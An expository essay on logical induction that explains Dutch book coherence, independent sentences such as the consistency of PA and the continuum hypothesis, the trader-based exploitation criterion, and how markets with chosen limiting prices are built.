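# What unexploitable beliefs leave undetermined on questions that never resolve

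## Prices, beliefs and questions that stay open

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is certain of a claim has credence 1 in it, and someone who finds it as likely as heads on a fair coin has credence 0.5. Philosophers, economists and statisticians often read these numbers as prices. Suppose a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person with credence 0.6 in the claim would be equally willing to buy or sell the share at 60 cents. On this reading, some beliefs are faulty in that an opponent who trades at the prices they set can profit however the facts turn out.

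Logical induction is a test of this kind for beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls a reasoner's beliefs acceptable, roughly, if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. Beliefs that pass the test converge over time and become consistent with logic. Yet on a claim that no proof or observation will ever settle, they can end up at almost any value. Explaining why requires some older ideas about betting and proof.

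### The Dutch book

Suppose Anna prices both "it will rain in Oslo tomorrow" and "it will not rain in Oslo tomorrow" at 60 cents. An opponent sells her one share of each for a total of $1.20.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share in "rain" pays | $1.00 | $0 |
| Share in "no rain" pays | $0 | $1.00 |
| Anna paid | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Anna's result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had priced both claims at 40 cents, the opponent would have bought both shares from her for 80 cents and collected $1. She is safe only if her two prices add up to $1. A set of bets that loses in every case is called a "Dutch book", a term from bookmakers' slang.

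An opponent can make a similar book against anyone whose prices break any of the other laws of probability. For example, if two claims exclude each other, a share in "one or the other" must cost as much as the two separate shares together. Suppose Anna prices the separate claims at 20 and 30 cents and the combined claim at 45. The opponent sells her the two separate shares for 50 cents and buys the combined share from her for 45. The payouts always cancel, so the opponent keeps 5 cents.

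The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability". De Finetti built a theory of probability on it in *La prévision* (1937). He called prices coherent if no opponent can make a Dutch book against them.

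Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, put the definition in symbols. A bookmaker posts a price B(θ) for each of finitely many claims θ₁, …, θₖ. An opponent then chooses a stake Sᵢ for each claim, positive to buy shares from the bookmaker and negative to sell. Let v(θᵢ) be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The bookmaker's balance at the end is

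S₁(B(θ₁) − v(θ₁)) + … + Sₖ(B(θₖ) − v(θₖ)).

The prices are coherent if no choice of stakes makes this sum negative under every assignment of true and false. Anna's prices are incoherent because a stake of −1 on each of her two claims makes the sum −0.20 in both columns of the table.

The converse, which matters more for what follows, is that if prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can lose for certain. Lehman (1955), in *On confirmation and rational betting*, and the mathematician John Kemeny proved this independently in the same year. When prices obey these laws, possible situations can be weighted so that a claim's price is the share of the total weight carried by the situations in which it is true. A price of 0.6 means those situations carry 60% of the weight. Under this weighting, the average gain from each bet is zero, so the average gain from any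 finite set of bets is also zero, and the total gain therefore cannot be negative in every situation.

This argument doesn't depend on what the prices are. Someone who prices rain at 3 cents and no rain at 97 is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who prices them the other way round. One of them will probably do badly tomorrow, but neither is guaranteed to lose whatever the weather. The restriction to finitely many bets matters, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who satisfy the basic axioms can still fall to other Dutch books if they break further rules, such as those about infinite collections of claims or how beliefs should change over time. Logical induction involves infinitely many days of trading, so it can require more than coherence at a single moment.

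Critics have long complained that coherence permits too much. The philosopher Alan Hájek said the resulting view licenses states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that the complaint misreads de Finetti, who also wanted people to reach their probabilities by reasoning rigorously from all the information they have. That may well be right as history, but it also implies that the rigour has to come from something other than the betting argument.

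### Proof and independence

In mathematics, a theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Standard set theory (ZFC) has axioms for sets, and mathematicians can do nearly all ordinary mathematics in it. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check any proof, so by working through all possible lists it will eventually print every theorem.

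Some sentences never appear on the printout, and neither do their negations. These sentences are independent of the theory, which means the theory neither proves nor refutes them.

Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both sets are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set has a size strictly between the two. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. Some such assumption is needed because a theory that proves a contradiction proves every statement.

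The other example is the sentence "PA is consistent", with PA itself as the base theory. Gödel coded proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express this sentence as "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, derives its unprovability from a theorem of Martin Löb, which states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, which is false, "if φ is provable, then φ" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the consistency of PA. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

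Showing that PA cannot refute the sentence either requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. A refutation would be a proof that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, no such number exists, so PA would have proved something false about the whole numbers. Almost all mathematicians think PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, and true axioms have no false consequences.

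Independence is always relative to a theory. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC can, because within ZFC one can construct the whole numbers as a set and check that PA's axioms hold there. Anyone who accepts proofs from ZFC therefore has an answer. The continuum hypothesis has no similar resolution, since it is independent of ZFC, the theory that most mathematicians already work in.

Logicians use models to explain independence. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The standard model of PA is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has non-standard models, which contain the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than all of them. By another theorem of Gödel's, a sentence that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory, so an independent sentence must hold in some models and fail in others. "PA is consistent" fails in certain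 non-standard models. In such a model, some element meets PA's definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1. But it is one of the extra elements, and the "proof" it codes would be infinitely long, so it gives no reason to distrust PA.

Coherence also fixes little here. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. Credences that give every theorem of PA the value 1 are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over the models of PA, with the credence in each sentence equal to the total probability of the models in which it holds. Giving probability p to a model in which PA is consistent and 1 − p to one in which it is not therefore produces coherent credences over all of arithmetic. The credence in "PA is consistent" is then p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Models of ZFC can be used in the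 same way to get any credence in the continuum hypothesis.

Coherence ties prices to one another. Someone who prices "PA is consistent" at 0.3 must price its negation at 0.7. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent then so is PA, so the same person must price "ZFC is consistent" at 0.3 or less. But coherence doesn't determine the prices themselves, which can change together as long as these relations hold.

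### Three kinds of open question

People call a question open for quite different reasons, and a wrong credence is a different sort of mistake in each case.

Some questions are decidable but undecided, meaning that the theory implies an answer nobody has found yet. The digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰ is a safe example, because a known method would produce it, although, as Yuan remarks, nobody has the computing power to do this in reasonable time. Famous conjectures are riskier examples. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper by citing mathematicians' uncertainty about the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had produced with the AI model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of code, and experts are still working through it, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the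 Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Mathematicians also may not know that a conjecture is decidable until someone proves it.

A credence in a decidable sentence can be wrong in the everyday sense. If the digit is an 8, a credence of 0.9 that it is a 7 is wrong, and enough calculation would show that. A credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits is also inaccurate, but it is sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation, and across many distant digits it would probably match the frequencies well. The calculation may never happen in practice, but it does in the idealised setting of logical induction, where the days go on for ever.

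Independent sentences are open in another way, because further deduction from the same axioms will not settle them. The two running examples differ in whether they clearly have a truth value. The consistency of PA does, since either some finite derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA exists or none does. A credence of 0.1 in it is therefore inaccurate if PA is consistent, even though PA could not then prove it. Philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value at all. If it has none, a credence in it cannot be inaccurate, and one could criticise the credence only on other grounds, for instance that it fits badly with axioms there is good reason to adopt.

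People have no agreed way of settling some claims outside mathematics. One example is the claim that Europe would have gone to war within the decade even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914. Historians can argue about it well or badly, but no archive contains the answer. Other claims can't be settled only because the evidence is lost. Cleopatra either sneezed on her tenth birthday or did not, so a credence about it is accurate or inaccurate, though nobody will ever find out which. It is less clear that there is a fact about the Sarajevo question for a credence to match. A critic of someone's credence about it may only be able to argue that it is unreasonable given what historians know, or that it conflicts with the person's other beliefs.

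De Finetti excluded such claims. He defined an "event" as a question for which the two bettors have agreed in advance what will count as a yes and what as a no. Berkovitz explains that a bet on an unverifiable claim never concludes, so nobody loses it, and betting cannot then separate coherent prices from incoherent ones. De Finetti allowed degrees of verifiability, including highly idealised kinds, so he did not think the boundary was sharp. Flaminio and colleagues are stricter, and give a claim the price 0 if every state of information that would decide it is out of the bettor's reach. The same states would decide its negation, so the negation also gets 0. That is a sensible price for a ticket that can never pay, but a strange degree of belief, since it treats the claim and its negation as equally hopeless.

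The case for exclusion is also weaker for pairs of bets than for single ones. Anna might, for example, price the Sarajevo claim and its negation at 60 cents each. Neither share will ever pay by itself, but a person who holds both is owed $1 whether or not the claim is true, and a market could pay that dollar at once without any information about 1914. This makes it possible to detect that her $1.20 total is 20 cents too high. No such arrangement can show whether 60 cents was a good price for the claim.

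### Why coherence is out of reach

Coherence relative to a theory requires credence 1 in every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. This is a further difficulty, and it arises even for ordinary decidable sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. So a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating anything. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

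Betting gives the same result. If someone prices each of the ten possible values of a distant digit at 10 cents, an opponent who has calculated that the digit is 8 can buy the share in 8 for 10 cents and collect $1. The seller cannot come out ahead in any mathematically possible situation, so this counts as a Dutch book, and the only prices that avoid it are $1 for the 8 and nothing for the rest. De Finetti's argument relies on an opponent who will exploit every logical possibility of a sure loss, "no matter how computationally demanding this might be", as Flaminio and colleagues put it.

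That seems the wrong verdict on the person with ten equal prices. She would fail the test even though her prices reflected what she knew, while someone who guessed 8 and put the whole dollar on it would pass by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that an intermediate credence in a logical truth can be the more rational one even though it leaves its holder open to a sure loss. More diligence would not solve the problem in general, because no mechanical procedure can tell, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. A reasoner who works by computation therefore cannot check each sentence before naming a price.

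I. J. Good in 1950 and Ian Hacking in 1967 proposed weaker versions of coherence for reasoners with limited powers of deduction. One natural version constrains the credences in two sentences only after someone has proved that the first implies the second. This removes the absurdity but doesn't determine what the credences should be before the proof, when a mathematician most needs them.

Logical induction weakens the opponent instead. Each day, a deductive process (a computable procedure for releasing theorems) publishes more theorems, the reasoner posts prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader must compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. The person with ten equal prices can now survive an opponent who knows one digit, because that opponent's profit is limited to 90 cents. But she cannot keep mispricing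 digits forever in a pattern that an efficient trader could spot. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure for setting such prices exists, though they describe it as impractical. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the procedure's price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

All this assumes that a share eventually pays, but it is not obvious what that would mean for an independent sentence. In the abstract of an August 2016 draft, Garrabrant and colleagues let a share pay $1 if someone proves the sentence. In the full paper, a month later, a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The difference hardly matters for a digit of π, because a true statement about the digit has a proof. It matters for the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC can neither prove nor disprove. If payment depends on a proof from ZFC, a share in the hypothesis and a share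 in its negation are both worthless. If payment depends on truth, the two together are worth $1, but no theorem of ZFC will ever show which one pays.

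## How the no-exploitation test treats a bet that never pays

In the full definition of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares each day, without waiting for them to pay, in every situation that the theorems released so far leave open. A share in the continuum hypothesis is therefore worth $1 in some situations and nothing in others for as long as the market runs. Under this definition, traders can use such shares to exploit some bad prices but not others.

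### Prices, theorems and worlds

A pricing is a computable rule that assigns every sentence of a formal language a fraction from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. The reasoner behind the market must buy or sell shares in any sentence at that day's price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to someone filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. In the market they construct, each column has only finitely many nonzero entries.

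The deductive process supplies the theorems. By day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, which contains everything from earlier days. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all the theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". These are the only requirements, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 can stay plausible until the deductive process releases theorems that exclude it. The condition is deliberately weak so that a computer can check it for any finite set of sentences. A computer has no general way to check whether an assignment is consistent with the whole theory, because a contradiction might take a very long proof to reach.

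On every day, an independent sentence φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. If φ were false in every plausible world on some day n, "not φ" would follow from Dₙ by propositional logic alone, so the theory would prove "not φ" and φ would not be independent. The same reasoning shows that φ can't be true in every plausible world. So if the theory is PA, there are always plausible worlds in which PA is inconsistent.

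### Why traders must be continuous

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. Each strategy is a formula that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. Suppose φ costs 40 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, and Garrabrant and colleagues record the result as

−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ.

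At today's prices this comes to −0.60 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0. The same is true of every trade, since a trader pays the listed price. A trade becomes profitable only if the shares turn out to be worth more or less than they cost.

A trader's orders may depend on prices. For example, φ and "not not φ" have the same truth value in every plausible world, so a trader can buy the cheaper sentence and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If they cost 50 and 60 cents, the trader buys 0.1 of a share in the first and sells 0.1 of a share in the second. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 1 cent.

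A trader must write out its formula for day n in polynomial time, but it can have facts built in from the start. "Buy one share of φ every day from day 1,000" is a valid trader even if nobody could have worked out that day 1,000 was the day to start. The logical induction criterion covers every trader that meets the time limit, including those that no one would have a reason to write down.

The formulas must also be continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues build them from prices and fractions using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero. They exclude abrupt rules because of sentences that refer to their own prices. One example is the sentence χ, "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", which arithmetic can express because the market is computable. With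 an abrupt rule, a trader could buy a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sell a share otherwise.

If the reasoner sets the price at 49 cents, χ is true and the trader has bought a share worth a dollar for 49 cents. If the reasoner sets it at 50 cents, χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader earns at least 50 cents at every possible price, and could do so again each day with a new sentence of this kind. A continuous trader can't do this, because to go from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, it must pass through a price at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices. With one such sentence a day, a logical inductor's prices for them get so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents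 they will fall on.

### Net worth and exploitation

A trader's holdings on day n are the sum of its trades so far. To find its net worth in a particular world, replace each share by $1 if the sentence is true in that world and by $0 if it is false. The trader can therefore have many different net worths on the same day, as plausible worlds disagree about its shares. Definition 3.5.1 of the 2016 paper collects the net worths from all days and all worlds plausible on those days:

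{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, and W(…) is the value of the holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the theorem on day 10. On day 9, the trader's nine shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, which would leave it $4.50 down. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 up on day 10 and $500 up on day 1,000. It exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed $4.50.

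Levine sums up the criterion as a ban on unlimited profit at limited risk, where "profit" has to include gains on paper in a single plausible world. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes this clearer by referring to the "possible values" of a trader's holdings.

A Dutch book requires more of the opponent than Definition 3.5.1 does. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which applies betting arguments to language models, defines the guaranteed profit of a set of bets as its lowest result over all consistent worlds, so the profit is positive only if the bets gain in every one. Under Definition 3.5.1, a trader can exploit a market without ever being sure of a profit, provided its losses are limited in all plausible worlds and its gains grow without limit somewhere among them. This is easier for traders to achieve,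 so the test is harder for the reasoner to pass.

### How to set prices that no trader exploits

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for setting inexploitable prices relies on the reasoner knowing each trader's daily formula before choosing that day's prices.

The simplest case has one question and one opponent. *Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game in which a player called Skeptic announces how many shares he would buy at each possible price. The number must vary continuously with the price, and a negative number means he sells. Another player, Forecaster, then chooses the price before the answer comes out. Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If there is a price at which Skeptic would not trade, Forecaster chooses it. Otherwise, continuity means Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price, so Forecaster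 sets the price at the full $1 if he buys and at $0 if he sells.

With many sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so the reasoner has to find the whole list of prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues start with any list of prices for the sentences that the trader's formula mentions. They raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, and cut off the results at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, implies that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

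At those prices, any sentence the trader buys must already cost $1, since otherwise the adjustment would have raised its price. Any sentence it sells must cost nothing, so the trader can't gain from either trade in any world. These ideal prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1.

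That handles one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many. A computer can list them all by pairing every program with every polynomial. It stops a program that exceeds the time its polynomial allows, and it counts a missing or invalid answer as no trade. The algorithm combines the traders into a single fund, which starts with one trader and adds the next one on the list each day.

Adding the traders' orders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget and scales down any order whose losses could exceed it. If an order could lose $4 in some plausible world where the trader has only $1 left, the algorithm reduces the order to a quarter of its size. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the fund includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar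 budget. The copy of trader k with budget b receives the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b is 2, so the fund can never be down more than $2 in a plausible world.

Suppose some trader exploited the market. Its copy with a large enough budget would make the same unlimited gains. The fund would receive a fixed fraction of those gains, minus at most $2 in losses from the other copies, so it would exploit the market too. But the reasoner sets each day's prices so that the fund's total gains always stay below $1. Therefore, no trader on the list exploits the market.

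These numbers also limit what each trader can win. If the copy of trader k with budget b gains V dollars in some plausible world, the fund gains at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇV − 2. This must be less than 1, so V is less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. For the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million, so an inexploitable market can post very bad prices for a very long time.

There is also no general way to know how long the bad prices will last. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can take any theorem and any margin of error and return a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. With such a function, a computer could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible for a theory like PA.

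The argument works for any ordering of the traders and any order of search through the prices. Different choices can lead to different markets, all of them unexploitable. One can even add a trader that holds the price of an independent sentence near a chosen value.

### Inconsistent prices on unsettled sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a trader profits from shares that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5.

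An actual pair of this kind is "PA is consistent" and "ZFC is inconsistent". PA proves that at least one of them is true, since it proves that if ZFC is consistent, so is PA. Assuming that ZFC is consistent and PA's axioms are true, PA proves neither sentence on its own.

| "PA is consistent" | "ZFC is inconsistent" | Value of the twenty shares | Net worth after paying $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |
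| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |

Before the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", all four rows are plausible and the trader might be $5 down. Afterwards the last row is ruled out, and the trader is at least $5 up in every remaining world. If it can keep buying at these prices, it gains at least another $5 a day and exploits the market. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* limits a set of bets to one share in total. On that scale, the guaranteed profit is 25 cents, and it disappears only if the two prices add up to at least $1.

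The trader is still $5 out of pocket in cash. But if shares paid only on proof, anyone could sell shares of φ every day and never have to pay out, so the price of φ would fall to $0, and so would the price of ψ. The price of "φ or ψ" would rise to $1, because PA proves it. The reasoner would then be certain that at least one of the two is true while giving each no chance. Counting unsettled shares in every plausible world prevents this, since at least one of the two is worth $1 in each of those worlds.

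As with Anna's two shares in the Sarajevo example, the trader is owed the money whichever of the two sentences is true. This weakens the objection that these gains are fictitious because nobody ever hands over the money. The objection would have more force against a gain that existed in only some of the plausible worlds, and Definition 3.5.1 counts some such gains too.

### Why one steady price goes unpunished

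Now consider a single independent sentence φ whose price stays at p, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that by day n a trader has bought S shares of it in total, counting sales as negative purchases. It has spent pS dollars, so its net worth is

- (1 − p)S in the plausible worlds where φ is true
- −pS in the plausible worlds where φ is false.

If S is positive, the trader is ahead in the worlds where φ is true and behind in the others. If S is negative, it is the other way round. The gain and the loss are also in a fixed proportion, because

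p × (1 − p)S + (1 − p) × (−pS) = 0.

This follows because every trade has zero value at that day's price. If the price never changes, the trader's accumulated holdings also have zero value at that price.

Suppose now that the trader must never be more than b dollars down in any plausible world. A buyer loses pS if φ is false, so pS can be at most b, and S at most b/p. Its gain if φ is true is (1 − p)S, which is therefore at most

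b(1 − p)/p.

By the same reasoning, a seller can gain at most bp/(1 − p). With a price of 90 cents and a $1 loss limit, the largest possible positions are as follows.

| | Position | Net worth if φ is true | Net worth if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 1.11 shares bought | +$0.11 | −$1.00 |
| Seller | 10 shares sold | −$1.00 | +$9.00 |

Trading back and forth makes no difference, because at a constant price only the net number of shares matters. A trader can exceed these gains only by accepting larger losses. If it buys one share every day at 90 cents, then after 1,000 days it is up $100 in worlds where φ is true and down $900 in worlds where φ is false. Its possible loss grows without limit along with its possible gain, so it does not exploit the market. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day also had growing losses in some worlds at first, but the deductive process eventually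 removed those worlds. The process never removes the worlds in which an independent sentence is false.

The derivation doesn't depend on whether φ is true. Suppose φ is "PA is inconsistent", the base theory is PA, and the price of φ stays at 90 cents. Nearly every mathematician would call that price badly wrong. A seller of ten shares gains $9 in the worlds where PA is consistent and loses $1 in the worlds where it is inconsistent. To gain more, the seller has to sell more shares, which also increases the possible loss. The worlds where PA is inconsistent stay plausible forever, so the seller can't gain without limit while keeping its risk limited. This holds even if the seller is certain that PA is consistent, or has a proof of it from ZFC.

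Whether a price of 90 cents is exploitable depends on which theorems the deductive process releases. If it released the theorems of ZFC instead, eventually no plausible world would make φ true, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent. The seller could then sell a share every day at 90 cents and keep the money in every remaining world.

The balance argument assumes that the price is constant. A price that swings forever, or drifts down to 0, gives traders opportunities that a constant one doesn't. The argument also applies to several sentences at once, but only to finitely many. Suppose their prices never change and come from positive weights on every combination of true and false that the theory allows. Under those weights, a trader's average net worth is always zero. If the trader never loses more than b in any of these combinations, it can gain at most b(1 − w)/w in a combination with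 weight w. A reasoner can therefore keep a finite set of such coherent prices fixed without being exploited, however odd they look.

With infinitely many sentences, w can be arbitrarily small, and the bound grows without limit as w shrinks. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 blog post, uses this to show that a reasoner can't keep all its prices fixed. Given an endless list of yes-or-no questions about which the theory has no axioms, the first m questions have 2ᵐ possible combinations of answers. Exactly one combination is correct, so their prices must add up to $1, and at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. A trader works through all the combinations for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next combination.

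Since prices never change, the trader always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk. On the day it reaches a combination that costs 2⁻ᵐ, it holds 2ᵐ shares, and its net worth is 2ᵐ − 1 dollars in the worlds where that combination is correct. For m = 20, this is over a million dollars. These peaks in net worth have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market, even though it never has a guaranteed profit and its gain disappears the next day, when it sells the shares for what it paid.

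The result applies even to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. A market that posted those prices every day from the start would fail the test. The post presents this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One would ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of worlds with total probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity in some world, whereas the present definition accepts occasional peaks. A comment on the post sketches an argument that constant prices would also fail the second version. A trader could buy longer and longer conjunctions of sentences, spending half as much on each as on the last and choosing them so that their prices fall at least as fast. It would then get at least one share with each purchase and could keep them all. If every sentence in the sequence were true, its net worth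 would go to infinity.

A logical inductor avoids the problem by changing its prices in response to traders. When the trader in the post tries to buy many shares in some cheap combination, the inductor takes that order into account before posting the day's prices. Even after the price of any particular sentence has almost settled, the prices of some further combinations always still have to move.

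## How to build an unexploitable market with a chosen price

Whoever builds the market can decide in advance where some of its prices will end up, although no reasoner can keep all its prices fixed and stay unexploited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a value, called the limiting price. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, without ever having more than one share at risk.

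For an independent sentence φ, the limiting price can't be 0. If it were, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but it would own more and more shares, each worth $1 in the worlds where φ is true, and those worlds stay plausible forever. The mirror-image strategy rules out a limiting price of 1. The builder can choose any fraction between 0 and 1.

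This result appeared on a research forum in the autumn of 2016 under the title "Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence", according to the November newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016). The proof adds a trader called Vice to the fund in the standard algorithm. Vice buys a sentence when its price is below a target and sells when the price is above it.

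### Universal inductors

The theorem is about universal inductors, which are logical inductors without axioms. Their beliefs are about an endless string of bits, and every string stays plausible forever because the deductive process releases nothing. Every day, a universal inductor posts a probability for each possible beginning of the string, such as 0.2 for "the string starts with 01". These probabilities must be computable, and they must obey the laws of probability every day, whereas those of an ordinary logical inductor only have to obey these laws in the limit. Traders bet at these prices on sentences such as "the third bit is 1 and the fifth is 0", and no polynomial-time trader may exploit the prices.

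The same universal inductor can be converted into a logical inductor for PA, ZFC or any other consistent theory whose theorems a computer can list. The conversion assigns each bit to a sentence of the theory. Each day, it discards all strings that conflict with the theorems released so far and rescales the probabilities of the remaining strings so that they add up to 1. This is ordinary conditioning, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms in this way gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

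Building a universal inductor requires changing the standard algorithm, which adjusts each price separately and so can post prices that break the laws of probability on a given day. The modified algorithm finds the furthest bit that any trader's formula mentions that day. If this is the tenth bit, the algorithm works with all the ways to divide probability among the 1,024 strings of ten bits. It shifts a division in the direction of the traders' net order, then moves to the nearest division that has no negative probabilities and adds up to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this step leaves at least one division unchanged. At that division, the net order either cancels out or amounts to selling strings whose price is already zero, so it can't make money in any world. Bits after the tenth get even odds until a trader's formula mentions them.

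### What "dense" means

By the theorem, the limiting prices of universal inductors are dense among all probability distributions over strings, including distributions that no computer could produce. For any distribution, even one that gives 99% to strings whose first hundred bits are all 1s, some universal inductor's limiting prices come as close to it as one likes. Fractions are dense among the numbers in the same sense, because there is a fraction as close as one likes to any number.

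Closeness here means weak convergence, which compares two distributions on finitely many quantities at a time. Each quantity must be continuous, meaning that reading enough bits of a string determines it to any desired precision. One example is the fraction of 1s among the first fifty bits. For any finite list of such quantities and any margin of error, the theorem provides a universal inductor whose limiting expectations are all within that margin of the chosen distribution's.

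The first half of the proof reduces this to a problem about finitely many prices. It divides the strings into finitely many cells, according to some of their early bits, so that each quantity is nearly constant within each cell. Replacing the quantities with these constants uses at most a third of the margin for the target distribution and at most another third for the inductor's limit. The builder can use the remaining third to round the cells' target probabilities to positive fractions that add up to 1.

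The remaining step is to show that for any finite division into cells and any positive fractions, one per cell, that add up to 1, some universal inductor has exactly those fractions as its limiting prices. With two bits, the cells might be 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the builder could choose the fractions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

### How Vice controls the price

The simplest example is one sentence φ with a target price of 90 cents. The two cells are the strings that make φ true and those that make it false, and Vice needs to trade only φ. If the price is p dollars, Vice buys 0.9 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. This rule is continuous and easy to compute. The table shows what one day's trade is worth at three prices.

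| Price of φ | Vice's trade | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | buys 0.4 shares | +20 cents | −20 cents | +16 cents |
| 80 cents | buys 0.1 shares | +2 cents | −8 cents | +1 cent |
| 95 cents | sells 0.05 shares | −0.25 cents | +4.75 cents | +0.25 cents |

The last column is never negative. In general, the average is

0.9 × (0.9 − p)(1 − p) − 0.1 × (0.9 − p)p = (0.9 − p)²,

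which is the square of the gap between the price and the target. In the earlier argument about constant prices, the average worth was always zero because the weights came from the market's own price. Here they come from Vice's target, so Vice's average worth rises whenever the market disagrees with the target, and it never falls.

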